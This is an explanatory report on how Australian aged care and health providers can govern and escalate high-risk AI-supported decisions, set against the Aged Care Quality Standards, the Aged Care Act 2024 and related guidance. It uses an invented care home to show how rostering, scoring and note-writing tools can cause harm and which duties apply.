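# When health and aged care providers should escalate high-risk AI-supported decisions

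## The decisions, the tools and the people who answer for them

Hospitals, aged care homes and home care services now use software to help make decisions about people's care. Some of it ranks patients by risk, some drafts the notes that the next shift will rely on, and some draws up the roster. An *AI-supported decision* is a decision about a person's care, or about the service, that software output informs, recommends or makes. This definition deliberately covers both a machine-learning model that predicts falls and a decades-old table of rules that flags a dangerous pair of medicines, because a missed warning does the same harm whichever kind of program missed it.

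Escalation means passing a high-risk AI-supported decision, or a question about the tool behind it, to someone with more clinical skill or more authority. Providers (the organisations that deliver the care) escalated decisions long before they had software. With software, one fault can affect hundreds of people before anyone connects the cases, and it can be less clear who made the decision.

### The tools

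The oldest kind of tool is the fixed-rule algorithm, which applies conditions written in advance the same way every time. Medicine-interaction warnings are the standard example, and Australian clinicians have had them for decades, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025). The guide warns that newer tools carry substantially different risks.

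A predictive model gets its rules from data instead. Developers fit it to past records with known outcomes, and it returns a score or probability for each new person. RMIT University and Telstra Health built one for Australian aged care homes. Indian Link reported that the tool searches nurses' existing records, including free-text notes, for 36 indicators of deterioration and links them to risks such as falls, depression and death. Telstra Health was still deploying the tool at the time, so the roughly 360 facilities that run the company's underlying record system are potential rather than confirmed users. The article gave no accuracy figures.

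Monitoring tools take input from a sensor, a microphone or an image. In English social care, the usual examples are falls-prevention and acoustic devices, which the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) groups as monitoring equipment with sensors. Many of these are simple alarms without machine learning. The hospital equivalent is scan-reading software, which can miss disease or flag disease that isn't there.

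Note-writing tools use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. An ambient scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Staff also use general chatbots to write notes, with or without permission. Nurses and care workers who are unsure of their English use ChatGPT to phrase progress notes and then can't tell when it has chosen the wrong word, according to Karina Peace, a consultant to more than 40 aged care providers (HelloCare, *AI use for progress notes is causing serious privacy and clinical risks*, 2026). The resulting note may describe an outcome that never happened. This is one consultant's account, but the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care also lists invented content, omissions and mishearings as faults of generative tools in general.

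Agents are the newest kind of tool. They carry out tasks with several steps, while chatbots only answer questions. In Ageing Australia's sector magazine, *Aged Care Today* (2026), the software firm ProcessX described an agent that gives care workers spoken guidance on infection control during a shift and checks that incident paperwork matches the home's policy and the law. ProcessX sells the agent with its partner, Druid AI, and the article doesn't name any home that uses it.

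### Informing, recommending, deciding

The kind of tool matters less for escalation than what its output does. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, which regulates Australian aged care, applies to its own use of AI a definition from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. In that definition the outputs are "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". For a provider's purposes these come down to three roles:

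- An output *informs* when it adds a fact or an estimate and leaves the choice open, as a fall-risk score on a screen does.
- It *recommends* when it names a course of action that a person then accepts or refuses.
- It *decides* when it takes effect without anybody choosing it. The Integrated Assessment Tool, whose algorithms set an older Australian's home care funding level and priority, is a public example.

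A tool's role depends on the workflow around it, so a provider can't determine that role from the product label. For example, a deterioration score informs a decision when a nurse considers it alongside the resident's blood pressure and her own impression. But if everyone who scores under 30 drops off the doctor's list for the week, the score determines who stays on the list, and staff may not have noticed that its role changed.

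A tool's role can also change over time. A scribe that begins to add recommended tests or treatments to its summaries has moved from informing to recommending, which in Australia makes it a medical device subject to regulation. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care cautions that an ordinary software update can introduce such changes without notice to the clinician. Habit can also change a tool's role without an update, because a nurse who accepts every recommendation has in effect let the software decide. This can happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to a different decision.

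### Who answers for the result

In an aged care home, the line of accountability starts with the care worker, who sees the resident most and has the least authority. The registered nurse and the treating doctor are above the care worker. In Australia, the doctor is usually a visiting general practitioner, not an employee. The next level is the clinical governance committee. Clinical governance is the set of roles, committees and checks a provider uses to keep clinical care safe and improve it. The committee reports to the executive, which reports to the governing body (the board or its equivalent). Hospitals have more layers but a similar structure.

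The governing body is accountable for the quality and safety of clinical care across the service, and for making everyone's responsibilities clear, according to *About clinical governance* by ARIIA, a research and innovation centre for Australian aged care. Two of ARIIA's other points are relevant to software: the provider stays accountable whoever delivers the care, including visiting doctors and contractors, and staff at every level should identify risks and promptly escalate them where necessary. ARIIA lists unclear escalation pathways among its examples of bad clinical governance. The strengthened Aged Care Quality Standards, in force since 1 November 2025, make clinical governance a distinct requirement under Standard 5. The wider organisational duties of the old Standard 8 are now mainly in Standard 2.

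None of that wording mentions AI, so applying it to AI-supported decisions is an inference. The inference seems reasonable, because a provider that is responsible for a contractor's work would presumably also be responsible for a program it chose and installed.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care explicitly tells individual clinicians to recognise their accountability for all AI outputs that inform a clinical decision, finding or record. The responsibility of those above them therefore adds to the clinician's and doesn't replace it. A nurse who accepts a bad suggestion is accountable for accepting it, and the governing body is accountable for the decision to allow the tool on the ward. Peace's impression is that managers and executives understand the risks of AI note-writing but don't realise that they are individually liable, and she sees the board as exposed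 too. Her view of the law is a consultant's opinion, not a court ruling.

The Commission's guidance addresses clinicians, but most people who work in an aged care home are not clinicians. A care worker who knows that Mr Novak is never this quiet may be the only person who can see that a reassuring score is wrong. Whether anyone acts on her observation depends on whether the home has given her someone to report it to.

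### An invented home with four decisions

A fictional aged care home with 120 residents uses four tools, each of which produces a different kind of decision. The home's software, people and figures are also fictional.

| Decision | What the software produces | Role of the output | Who acts on it first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Daily summary | A short paragraph that condenses the day's notes on each resident | Informs | The night nurse, at handover |
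| 2. Deterioration score | A number from 0 to 100 for each resident every morning | Informs | The registered nurse, who chooses whom to see first |
| 3. Antipsychotic suggestion | A prompt to give more of an as-needed antipsychotic to a resident with dementia who shouts in the evening | Recommends | The nurse on shift, and the doctor who prescribes |
| 4. Night roster | A roster with four care workers overnight where there used to be five | Decides, unless the manager steps in | The home's manager |

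Even the summary, which looks harmless, could delay a resident's care if the deterioration model, like the RMIT tool, works from the home's free-text notes and the summaries go into those notes. Suppose a care worker writes that a resident ate half her lunch and seemed drowsy, but the summary leaves out the drowsiness. The next morning's score is then lower than it should be, and the nurse sees somebody else first. This could happen even if each tool had passed its own test.

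The antipsychotic suggestion involves a restrictive practice, which the law treats separately. A restrictive practice is any practice that restricts a person's rights or freedom of movement, including the use of sedating medicine to control behaviour.

The roster is an AI-supported decision even though it includes no patients, because it is about the service and a resident who falls at three in the morning will wait longer for help.

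### Case escalation and tool escalation

In *case escalation*, a clinician reviews one decision about one person, before it takes effect or soon after. In *tool escalation*, a committee, the executive or the governing body considers whether and how a tool may be used. The invented home shows why a provider that does one well still needs the other.

Suppose the home relies on case escalation alone. The deterioration model misses one in ten of the residents who go on to fall ill, but four in ten of those who speak little English, because staff write shorter notes about them. Even good nurses won't notice this, because each sees only a few missed cases over several months, and each case looks like bad luck. The pattern shows only when missed cases are counted across the home, so someone has to count them and have the power to restrict the tool. This example is invented, but the Australian Commission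 on Safety and Quality in Health Care refers to documented cases in which AI tools disadvantaged groups that were underrepresented in the training data.

Suppose the home relies on tool escalation alone. The clinical governance committee examines the antipsychotic software, finds the evidence acceptable and approves it. One evening the software suggests another dose for a man who is shouting because he has a urinary infection. The suggestion is wrong even though the approval was reasonable, and the committee is not available at night to review it, so someone with clinical training has to assess the man.

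Escalating individual cases can do little about the risk from the roster, which is a slightly slower response for 120 people. There is no single person for a clinician to examine. The provider can address this risk only by deciding what the tool itself may do, in this case whether it may cut night staff without a manager's approval.

The two routes inform each other. A reviewer can override the software by replacing its result with their own decision, and a month's record of how often nurses did so is about the best evidence a committee could have on whether a tool works. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care asks clinicians for something close to this pairing of routes, without using either term. It says they should immediately escalate any risk, near miss or harm within the organisation, and also contribute to governance forums on how the tool performs over time.

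Two sorts of rule can set off either kind of escalation. A threshold is a stated level of a measured quantity, such as a score above 80 or a third error in a month. A categorical trigger is a type of decision or event that always requires escalation, whatever the score. In the invented home, any suggestion of a sedating medicine to control behaviour could be one.

### How many providers use such tools, and how many govern them

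Most of the survey figures for hospitals come from the United States, and they vary widely depending on the question asked. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* that 88% of 233 health systems were using AI internally in mid-2025. Fierce Healthcare reported in *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* that 75% of 120 systems used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% the year before. The same research firm, Eliciting Insights, worked on both surveys, yet its two figures for 2025 are 29 points apart. Most large American systems seem to use some AI, but the gap between the 2025 figures suggests that comparing the two surveys is not a reliable way to measure the trend.

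Governance lags behind use. In the mid-2025 survey, only 17% of systems had both a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. Requiring both is a demanding test, and nearly 70% of finance chiefs reported some governance. A year later, UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reported that 63% of health systems had an AI strategy that was still developing or ad hoc, although 92% tested outside vendors' tools before deployment. UPMC is a hospital group that has built its own platform for testing AI. Its figures come from just over two dozen leaders, so each respondent accounts for about four percentage points.

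The best-known figure for Australian medicine comes from a poll of newsGP readers about general practice. Wisbey (2025) reported that the share of respondents using AI scribes rose from 22% in August 2024 to 40% in November 2025. The Medical Republic, in *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?*, pointed out that the poll asked about use "in your general practice", so a doctor could truthfully answer yes if only a colleague used one.

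There is much less data on AI use in aged care. *Nursing Homes Lag Other Health Care Settings in AI Adoption* (2025), a Skilled Nursing News article on a study of Census Bureau data, reports that the share of American nursing facilities using AI rose from 3.1% in 2023 to 4.5% in 2025, compared with 8.3% for health care as a whole. The Bureau asked businesses of every size whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, which partly explains why 8.3% and 88% can both describe American health care. The nursing home figure may also be too low, because a manager who never bought "AI" might well answer no even if the facility's software includes it. Scott Code of LeadingAge, the association of American non-profit aged care providers, told Skilled Nursing News that most AI in nursing homes comes as features inside existing systems, such as fall detection.

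Of the 1,085 social care providers in England that answered the Department of Health and Social Care's survey in early 2025, 73% kept digital care records, 63% used digital rostering and 43% used sensor monitoring. AI features would be introduced through these systems. The department did not count AI use, and it cautioned against using the voluntary survey to plan for the whole sector.

Australian aged care appears to have no current figure for the use of AI, and none for AI governance. What exists is indirect:

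- Egan, in *ACIITC survey reveals Australian aged care providers lack digital innovation*, described a survey of 165 providers, later than 2020 but now several years old, that found little use of predictive analytics and relatively strong digital leadership at board level.
- In Ausmed's *How AI will transform aged care*, George Gouzounis, who chairs an industry group on AI adoption, took from a government skills report of August 2025 that adoption was early and uneven and that staff were often using AI tools without a formal policy. He gave no percentages.
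- Saadeldin (2026), in *AI adoption insights*, found that more than half of small and medium businesses in health and education were using AI. About half of the users in all industries checked outputs before these affected customers. Aged care has no separate line in those results.

The newsletter Age Friendly claims that most aged care providers have no formal AI policy, which is plausible, but it gives no figures. The closest figures come from a 2026 US survey by LeadingAge of just over 100 professionals at non-profit aged care organisations. It found that 34% had a defined team or committee overseeing data governance under documented policies, and another 40% had an informal arrangement. Data governance covers who owns the records and where they may go, so a home could have good data governance and still have nobody with the authority to switch off a model that predicts when residents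 will deteriorate.

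## What Aged Care Quality Standard 8 and its successor require

Government-funded aged care providers in Australia have to meet the Aged Care Quality Standards, and the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission checks whether they do. Until 31 October 2025, the organisational duties were in Standard 8, "Organisational governance". The strengthened Standards replaced it on 1 November 2025, when the Aged Care Act 2024 began. Neither version has a clause about AI, so providers have to use their general duties about risk, incidents and accountability to work out when to escalate an AI-supported decision.

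### The five requirements of Standard 8

The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Standard 8 Organisational governance* contains the full wording. Its general statement, 8(2), is that the governing body is accountable for delivering safe and quality care. A provider had to demonstrate each of the five requirements in 8(3)(a) to (e). The Commission's *Previous Aged Care Quality Standard 8* explains what assessors expected in practice.

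Requirement (a) was that people who receive care ("consumers", in the old wording) take part in developing, delivering and evaluating it. The examples of evidence include having consumer representatives on the groups that direct development projects. On a natural reading, a home that wanted to put listening devices in bedrooms should have asked the residents first.

Requirement (b) made the governing body accountable for care and for a culture of safety. The Commission looked for evidence that the governing body "asks for and receives" the information it needs. Asking matters with software because a board that waits for management to mention a tool may never learn that it exists.

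Requirement (c) listed six systems that had to work across the whole organisation: information management, continuous improvement, financial governance, workforce governance, regulatory compliance, and feedback and complaints. Workforce governance meant that staff had clear responsibility for safety and quality, and enough authority to act on it. The guidance also includes a question about whether everyone knows who governs and monitors services from outside specialists. The same question applies to software vendors, although they aren't quite outside specialists in that sense.

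Requirement (d), on risk management, is the one closest to escalation. It called for effective systems to manage "high-impact or high-prevalence risks", respond to abuse and neglect, support people to live the best life they can, and prevent and manage incidents. The guidance adds expectations that the requirement itself leaves out:

- Providers should escalate risks to people's health, safety and well-being, either inside the organisation or to a relevant outside body.
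- They should reduce or remove a risk in a time that matches its level and its effect on people.
- They should keep watching the risk and act if it grows.
- They should pick up near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but didn't.

The first of these is broad enough to cover both case escalation and tool escalation, although the Commission didn't write it with software in mind. A nurse who calls the doctor about one resident is escalating a risk inside or outside the organisation, and so is a manager who takes a faulty scoring tool to the board or reports it to the medical device regulator.

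Requirement (e) applied only to providers that gave clinical care. It called for a clinical governance framework that covered antimicrobial stewardship (careful use of antibiotics and similar medicines), reducing the use of restraint, and open disclosure (telling people frankly when their care has gone wrong).

The Commission expected a provider's structures to suit its size, setting and the risks of its care, so a 20-bed home didn't need the same committees as a national chain.

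### What changed in November 2025

According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Strengthened Aged Care Quality Standards* (2025), the outcome statements in the Standards are legal obligations under the Aged Care Rules 2025, and the numbered actions under each outcome describe what a provider can do to meet it. Skipping an action is therefore not automatically a breach, but the provider needs another way to achieve the outcome.

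While the Rules were in draft, the providers' association Ageing Australia (2025) asked the government for clearer wording and for a map from the old requirements to the new ones. For Standard 8 the map looks roughly like this:

| Standard 8 | Strengthened Standards | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) Consumer engagement | Outcome 2.1 | An action under Outcome 2.3 adds that providers engage workers in designing the systems they have to use |
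| (b) Culture and accountability | Outcomes 2.2a, 2.2b and 2.3 | The governing body must also oversee all of the provider's operations |
| (c) Organisation-wide systems | Outcomes 2.3 (quality system), 2.6a and 2.6b (complaints), 2.7 (information), 2.8 and 2.9 (workforce) | Accurate and current information about each person is now a binding duty; financial governance has no outcome of its own in Standard 2 |
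| (d) Risk management | Outcomes 2.4 (risk), 2.5 (incidents), 3.3 (communication) and 5.5 (clinical risks) | The duty to escalate is in the binding text |
| (e) Clinical governance | Outcome 5.1, with 5.2 on antimicrobials and actions on restraint (3.2.7) and open disclosure (2.3.6) | Providers must make clinical governance part of corporate governance |

The expectation to escalate risks was in the guidance for Standard 8 and is now law. Section 15-20(7) of the Rules, as published on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), requires providers to ensure that risks to individuals, and changes and deterioration in their condition, "are escalated and communicated as appropriate". "As appropriate" leaves the provider to decide who should be told of a risk, how quickly, and at what level of risk. The outcome statements do not include the earlier idea that speed should match the level of risk,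 although one action is for providers to support workers to escalate risks in a timely manner. Providers can still keep the earlier rule, which is more useful, as their own policy.

The actions also allow more people to start an escalation. Residents, their supporters and visiting practitioners should have a process for escalating concerns (action 3.3.3). Workers, including those who speak English as a second language, should have access to supervision and escalation (action 2.9.3). Some of these second-language speakers use chatbots to phrase their notes, so a provider that wants reports of bad AI wording needs a reporting route that doesn't require good written English.

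Outcome 2.3 has the broadest wording. It requires the governing body to "maintain oversight of all aspects of the provider's operations". The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission repeats this phrase without qualification on its page about the outcome. We can reasonably infer that this includes software, since a tool that ranks residents or sets the roster is part of the provider's operations. But oversight requires less than approval, and nothing in the outcome suggests that the board has to vote on every tool.

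#### "High-impact or high-prevalence"

Outcome 5.5 keeps the phrase from requirement (d) but changes "or" to "and", requiring providers to identify, monitor and manage "high impact and high prevalence risks" in clinical care. The duty still appears to cover risks that are severe, common or both. Read strictly, "and" could limit it to risks that are both, which would be narrower than before, but the actions under the outcome make that reading unlikely. They cover choking, continence, falls, nutrition, mental health, oral health, pain, pressure injuries and sensory impairment, and the list is expressly not complete. Choking is serious but does not happen to most residents in a given month, while poor oral health is very common but seldom an emergency.

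Neither version attaches numbers to the phrase, which describes risks to people rather than kinds of software. A falls model matters under Outcome 5.5 because falls are on the list, however simple the model is. How a provider scores the risk of a particular decision is a separate question.

#### Which providers the Standards bind

The Act sorts providers into six registration categories, and the Standards apply to them unevenly:

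- Standards 1 to 4, which include the governance duties of Standard 2, bind categories 4 (personal care and support at home), 5 (nursing and transition care) and 6 (residential care).
- Standard 5 binds categories 5 and 6. A category 4 provider is also bound by its clinical governance outcome, 5.1, if it delivers care management or restorative care management.
- Standards 6 and 7 bind residential care only.

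The Standards do not apply to categories 1 to 3. Category 2 covers assistive technology and home modifications, so a firm registered only to supply devices to older people at home has none of these governance duties, even if its devices contain a predictive model. It must still follow the Aged Care Code of Conduct, which applies to every registered provider.

#### No mention of AI

None of the seven Standards' outcome statements mentions AI or algorithms. Among the actions on clinical care, the closest is a request that providers work towards a digital clinical information system (action 5.1.5). The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's guidance to governing bodies on Standard 2 covers cyber incidents, record audits and equipment in some detail, and suggests reviewing new technologies that could improve record keeping, but it doesn't discuss AI. The Commission's *AI transparency statement*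 covers only the Commission's own use of AI, and the Commission appears to have published no equivalent for providers.

### The Act, the Code and the people they reach

The Standards mostly bind the provider as an organisation, while the Aged Care Act 2024 places duties on both providers and individuals. Under the Act, registered providers must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their conduct doesn't harm the health and safety of the people in their care, and "responsible persons" must exercise due diligence so that the provider complies.

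Section 12 of the Act, on the Federal Register of Legislation (2024), defines that term. According to a law firm's summary in Mondaq's *The aged care revolution*, the term covers two groups in a non-government provider: everyone responsible for executive decisions, including all members of the governing body, and people with significant influence over planning. Someone who decides which software 30 homes will use could fall into the second group, depending on how much influence they really have, but this is an inference.

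Directors don't need to know how a model works to meet their duty, but they probably need more than a budget paper about licence fees. The Australian Institute of Company Directors told boards in a guide to the reforms (AICD (2023)) that directors need clear oversight of the quality of services on the ground, even though they may not deliver any. The regulator, the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, similarly describes governing body members in *Obligations and accountabilities* as "ultimately responsible and accountable" for high-quality care.

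The Code of Conduct, in section 14-5 of the Rules, requires providers, responsible persons and aged care workers to promptly raise and act on concerns that may affect the quality and safety of services. A care worker who believes that a resident's reassuring score is wrong therefore has a legal duty to speak up, although the section does not mention scores. A note to section 14-10, which sets out whom the Code binds, lists civil penalties for workers and responsible persons among the provisions relevant to compliance. It therefore seems that somebody who knew of a faulty tool and did nothing could be personally liable.

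#### Who sits on the board and who advises it

Section 157 of the Act also requires a provider's governing body to have a majority of independent non-executive members and at least one member with experience of providing clinical care, unless the provider is exempt (Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, *Provider governance obligations*, 2023). The Commission lists exemptions that include categories 1 to 3, Aboriginal Community Controlled Organisations, and providers with fewer than 40 older people and fewer than five board members. No rule requires a member who understands software, so a board can comply and still have nobody who would think to ask how a vendor tested its model.

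Two advisory groups could fill part of that gap. According to the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission, providers in categories 5 and 6 must have a quality care advisory body as a condition of registration. This body advises the governing body on the quality of care, so it is a sensible place to send figures on missed deteriorations or overrides. Providers must also offer, at least once every 12 months, to set up a consumer advisory body. If one exists, the governing body must consider its feedback and explain in writing how it did so. Residents who object to bedroom sensors through this body would therefore get a written answer.

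### Serious incidents

Most of these duties have no deadline. The exception is the Serious Incident Response Scheme, which requires providers to report certain incidents to the Commission, including unreasonable use of force, sexual misconduct, psychological abuse, unexpected death, theft by a worker, neglect, unexplained absence and improper use of a restrictive practice. Since 2021, providers have had 24 hours from becoming aware of a priority 1 incident to report it, and 30 days to report the others. A priority 1 incident is broadly one that caused or could have caused harm needing treatment, or that gives grounds to call the police.

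The scheme classifies incidents by what happened to the person, and its definitions are broad enough to cover harm that began with a tool, although it has no category for software faults. Neglect in the Rules includes delivering services in a way that exposes someone to the risk of serious injury or illness, and the Rules expressly treat dehydration and malnutrition as serious. Suppose the invented home's deterioration score keeps rating a resident as low risk while she drinks less and less, and the nurse, who sees the highest-risk residents first, doesn't see her for five days. The home may have a reportable case of neglect even though nobody meant any harm, and if she needs treatment, it has a day to report it.

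Similarly, unexpected death includes a death that the home didn't take reasonable steps to prevent. Whether relying on a low score was reasonable would then depend on what the home knew about the score's accuracy, and a home that had never checked would struggle to show that it was.

Most AI errors will not meet these definitions. For example, a summary that omits a resident's drowsiness, and that the night nurse happens to correct, belongs in the provider's own incident system. The time limits are also a reason for the night nurse to know the escalation route in advance, because 24 hours is too short to work out who decides whether an incident is reportable.

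### From general duties to duties about software

Five duties that people often recommend for AI governance can be traced to this wording. The amount of inference varies a good deal.

| Duty about AI tools | Text | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep a register of tools | Use a risk management system to identify, manage and continuously review risks to individuals (Outcome 2.4) | Software that can delay or misdirect care is a source of risk, and a provider can't review tools it hasn't listed |
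| Give each tool a named owner | Use a quality system (Outcome 2.3), which sets out accountabilities for different roles (action 2.3.2) | Those accountabilities extend to software, and naming a person is the practical way to assign them |
| Record AI errors as incidents | Use an incident management system to respond to and learn from incidents (Outcome 2.5), near misses included (action 2.5.1) | A wrong output that affected care, or nearly did, is an incident or a near miss |
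| Report to the governing body | Oversight of all aspects of operations (Outcome 2.3) | A governing body can't oversee tools that nobody tells it about |
| Disclose a tool's part in harm | Practise open disclosure when things go wrong (action 2.3.6); act with honesty and transparency (Code of Conduct) | A frank account of the harm includes what the software contributed |

The requirement to record errors takes the least inference from the text. Action 2.5.1 covers incidents and near misses "in connection with the delivery of funded aged care services", with no exception for those that involve software. In practice, though, staff record what they see, so if a summary drops a warning sign and the resident goes to hospital two days later, they will probably record only a hospital transfer. The quality system should include analysis of the underlying causes of incidents (action 2.3.2). A box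 on the form where staff can note whether software informed the decision would be a simple way to make that possible, though no clause requires one.

The register is nearly as well supported, but it's harder to complete than it sounds. A provider knows what it bought but may not know which features arrived in an update, or which chatbot a care worker has on her phone. Unapproved chatbots also raise a problem under Outcome 2.7, which requires information about a person to be accurate, current and confidential. HelloCare wrote in January 2026 that the federal health department had reportedly scrutinised several providers after staff entered sensitive material about residents into AI tools. The article is weak evidence because it does not identify the providers and confuses the old Act with the new one, but general duties of this kind could certainly support such an inquiry.

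The derivation of a named owner is the weakest of the five, because a committee could hold the accountability and still satisfy the text. The case for a single person rests on how organisations behave, since somebody has to read the vendor's notice of an update when it arrives.

The guidance to governing bodies supplies some of the missing detail on board reporting. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission expects the governing body to use a risk register for strategic risks and to review the risks that others escalate to it. In the Commission's worked example, which covers equipment, the board should see reports on maintenance and suitability, check them against incidents and feedback, and deal with any problems. A fall sensor is surely equipment, which Outcome 4.1 already requires to be safe. A scoring model on the supplier's server may not be, but a provider could use almost the same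 reporting arrangement for it. The Commission's consultation draft, *Draft Standard 2 The Organisation* (2024), also expected the board to monitor subcontracted providers. That was only a draft, and a software vendor doesn't deliver care, but it suggests that the regulator thinks oversight should extend to work done outside the organisation.

The disclosure requirement appears in an action rather than an outcome, so the Code of Conduct has to make it binding. The text also leaves unclear how large a part the software must have played before disclosure is required. If a woman with a low score falls before the nurse reaches her, the home may not know whether a better score would have changed anything. It can still tell her family that the nurse used a score to decide whom to see first, and that the home is looking into whether this mattered.

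### Testing the derivation on the night roster

The tool that cut the hypothetical home's night shift from five care workers to four is a hard case because it makes no decision about any individual resident.

The Standards cover rostering rather well. Outcome 2.8 requires the provider to show that it understands and manages its workforce needs, and action 2.9.2 requires it to deploy the number and mix of workers needed for safe care. In its guidance, the Commission tells governing bodies to monitor how the organisation rosters its workers. Of the home's four tools, the roster is therefore the only one whose task the regulator has expressly asked the board to monitor, although the guidance does not mention software doing that task.

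The legal minimums are less helpful. Action 2.8.1 refers to two of them, a minimum average of direct care minutes and a registered nurse on site and on duty at all times. A program could meet both and still leave the night shift unsafe. Because the care minutes are an average, it can take a worker off the night shift and add the hours to the afternoon. The nurse requirement doesn't prevent this, since the nurse isn't one of the five care workers. If the home set only those two limits, the program might rate a thinly staffed night shift as efficient.

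The remaining duty is the general one in Outcome 2.4 to identify and review risks. It's fair to infer from this that the home should compare falls, call-bell times and unanswered calls before and after the change, and escalate the tool if they get worse. But no clause requires a cut from five to four to go to the board, or to anyone above the manager, so a provider that wants such a rule has to write it.

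Staff may notice the problem first. Action 2.3.1 requires the provider to engage workers in planning and designing the systems they must use, including rosters. According to UA.News' *Australia unveils workplace AI guidelines*, which relays a Guardian report, a federal best-practice guide for employers lists scheduling problems among the risks of workplace AI. The article also reports that the employment minister warned against introducing the technology without proper consultation. The guide is advice for all industries and does not set staffing levels.

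### The equivalent for hospitals

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care wrote a separate set of standards for hospitals, the National Safety and Quality Health Service (NSQHS) Standards. Standard 1, on clinical governance, closely resembles the aged care duties. It requires the governing body to lead a culture of safety, endorse the clinical governance framework, make sure that roles are clear and monitor what the organisation does about incidents. Other actions cover risk management, open disclosure and health records. The second edition, from 2017, is also technology-neutral, so the five derivations above would work for a hospital with different clause numbers.

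Hospital accreditation assessors check individual actions, so open disclosure carries more direct weight in hospitals than in the strengthened aged care Standards. Hospitals also have a whole standard on recognising and responding to acute deterioration, with protocols for escalating care, whereas aged care has one sentence in Outcome 3.3. The hospital standard on deterioration is also number 8, so an organisation that runs both a hospital and an aged care home should make sure that any policy citing "Standard 8" specifies which one it means.

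The larger difference is in guidance. In August 2025, the body that writes the hospital standards published AI guidance for clinicians. Nurses in aged care homes can also use it, but it doesn't cover what their employer should put before the board.

### Whether technology-neutral wording is enough

There is a reasonable case for leaving the Standards as they are. Their neutral wording covers both a 20-year-old table of medicine interactions and a new language model, whereas vendors could argue that a rule about "AI" doesn't apply to their product. Neutral wording also doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, and it keeps responsibility with the provider, who can't answer a complaint by showing that the tool met a technical checklist.

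The objection is that the wording doesn't settle how to test a tool, who may override it or when to tell the board, so a provider can read every clause and still not know what to do. In slides from May 2026, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care described a related gap between Australia's economy-wide AI principles and their practical application in health care. It also observed that the sector is deploying tools rapidly, often ahead of robust evidence (ACSQHC, 2026).

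In the best-known Australian failure, assessors could not override the government's Integrated Assessment Tool. A group of senators responded with a bill requiring such tools to support professional judgement and not replace it. By July 2026 the bill had passed the Senate but not the lower house, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The case shows that broad commitments to person-centred care didn't produce an override by themselves, and it is sometimes taken as proof that AI-specific law is necessary. It can't show that the Quality Standards failed, because they bind providers and the tool belongs to the government.

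Government policy has so far changed little for providers. The health department reviewed the regulation of AI in health care in 2025, and the strengthened Standards took effect that November without an AI clause. The five AI safety priorities that iTnews reported in July 2026 include a framework for automated decisions, but that framework is for federal agencies. *Australia on the verge of an aged care AI boom* (Cooper, 2026) reported that a five-year federal plan for aged care includes developing an AI framework, and that in April this work was still at the stage of assessing research and safety controls.

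England issued its first national AI guidance for children's and adult social care in November 2026, covering governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026). The guidance is non-statutory and mainly for local authorities, though the departments behind it intend its principles to apply to other care organisations. It is too new for anyone to know whether it changes what providers do.

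Such guidance would probably do more to fix the Australian problem than a new offence would. The existing duties seem strong enough to hold a provider to account after a tool has contributed to serious harm. They help much less beforehand, when a manager has to decide whether she has the authority to approve a drop from five night staff to four. The regulator could clarify this with a few worked examples under Outcomes 2.3 and 2.4, without needing Parliament to act.

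## What makes a decision high risk

The strengthened Standards require providers to escalate risks "as appropriate" but don't specify how large a risk has to be before it is escalated, so each provider has to rate its own AI-supported decisions. Regulators and governments have published several schemes that could help, but these can give the same tool quite different ratings because they are based on different features of a decision.

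### Eight criteria

*Severity* is how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. A wrong insulin dose can kill a resident, whereas a poor suggestion for an afternoon activity is unlikely to cause serious harm. Raters need to agree beforehand whether they are scoring the usual outcome or the worst realistic one. Otherwise, one sensible rater could score a falls tool as minor because most falls cause only bruises, while another scores it as major because a few break a hip.

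*Likelihood* is the chance that a wrong output leads to harm. It is lower than the chance of a wrong output, because staff catch some errors. It also depends on the period being assessed. The invented home's summary tool writes 120 summaries a day, or 43,800 a year. If one in 10,000 led to harm, the risk would look tiny to someone rating a single summary, but about four summaries a year would lead to harm.

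A decision is riskier when an error could cause harm that nobody can undo, such as a stroke. A kitchen can correct a wrong meal order the next day, and a home can move a resident back from the dementia unit, although she may have lost her old room by then. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets AI policy for Australian federal agencies, treats reversibility as part of severity. Its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) classes a limited and reversible loss of access to a service as minor, and a widespread and irreversible one as severe.

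*The time left to correct an error* affects when a review has to happen. A check the next morning would be soon enough for a recommendation to cut a resident's physiotherapy, because staff would have weeks to spot the mistake before she lost much strength. It would be too late for a sedative that a nurse gives at eight in the evening, which leaves almost no time to correct a mistake.

The same mistake also harms some people more than others. A hospital patient with a broken wrist will probably ask about an unfamiliar tablet, but a resident with advanced dementia may just swallow it, and it will affect her more if she weighs 45 kilograms. A frail person can still complain very effectively, but in aged care, frailty and difficulty objecting often occur together. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), Australian government guidance for organisations of all kinds, includes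 questions about whether a system affects people with extra legal protection and whether any harm would be difficult to contest.

A decision is riskier when the AI output takes effect automatically than when it only informs a person, because no one has the chance to catch a mistake first.

*Visibility* is how easily someone would notice the error. An empty shift on a roster is obvious, but a summary that leaves out a fall reads as smoothly as a complete one. The National AI Centre considers a system riskier when harm from a failure can go unrecognised for a long time. Visibility can also get worse over time. In a review of medical software, Australia's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), heard that some users check outputs less rigorously after a short trial period (*Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial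 Intelligence*, 2025).

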